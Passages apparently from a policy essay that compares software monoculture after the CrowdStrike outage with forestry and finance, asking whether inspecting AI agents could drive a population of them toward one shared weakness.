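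Kroll's *CrowdStrike Incident and Systemic Cyber Risk in the Context of EU Regulations* lists three sets of European rules on digital resilience, which took effect between October 2024 and March 2025. The outage happened before then, so a legal duty to follow these rules cannot have been a cause, though some companies may have prepared for them early.

Compliance therefore probably increased demand for monitoring software in general. It explains much less about why so many organisations chose CrowdStrike, since competitors offered the same convenience. If CrowdStrike had a larger share among companies that face audits than among similar companies that don't, after allowing for price and quality, that would suggest compliance favoured CrowdStrike in particular.

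An auditor who confirms that a company runs a monitoring program also learns little about whether the program's next update will work. Nolan doubts that another rule would solve the problem. She accepts that a second security product may not be worth the expense for a single organisation, but asks whether all the hospitals in a region should depend on the same product, since none could then help its neighbours during an outage.

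### How AI agents differ from trees and bonds

In both forestry and finance, people favoured what they could check, and their checks missed a weakness that many of the chosen trees or securities shared. This shows that the sequence in the argument can occur. The corn crop also came to share a weakness, but the reason was cheaper labour, so a monoculture of AI agents would not by itself be evidence that inspection caused it. The cases also do not show how often easy inspection leads to trouble. They are well known because something went wrong, and historians rarely write about standard designs that passed inspection and then worked.

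The inspectors in these cases also stood outside the population they inspected. A forestry office could decide what to plant across a whole district, but AI agents would each choose their own partners, so an unusual agent could survive by finding a few willing clients. A bad choice could also be harder to reverse, since nobody could order every client to switch at once.

AI agents differ from trees in that their owners can redesign them to pass an inspection, much as banks built securities around a rating model. Owners could respond to an inspection by making their agents safer, or by finding an easier way to pass it. Scott makes a related point about taxpayers, who, unlike trees, could flee, evade or revolt, so officials had to anticipate their reactions.

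Owners can also copy software far faster than anyone can grow a forest. A flawed design might spread through a population of agents in weeks, but owners could replace it just as quickly if someone had kept an alternative ready.
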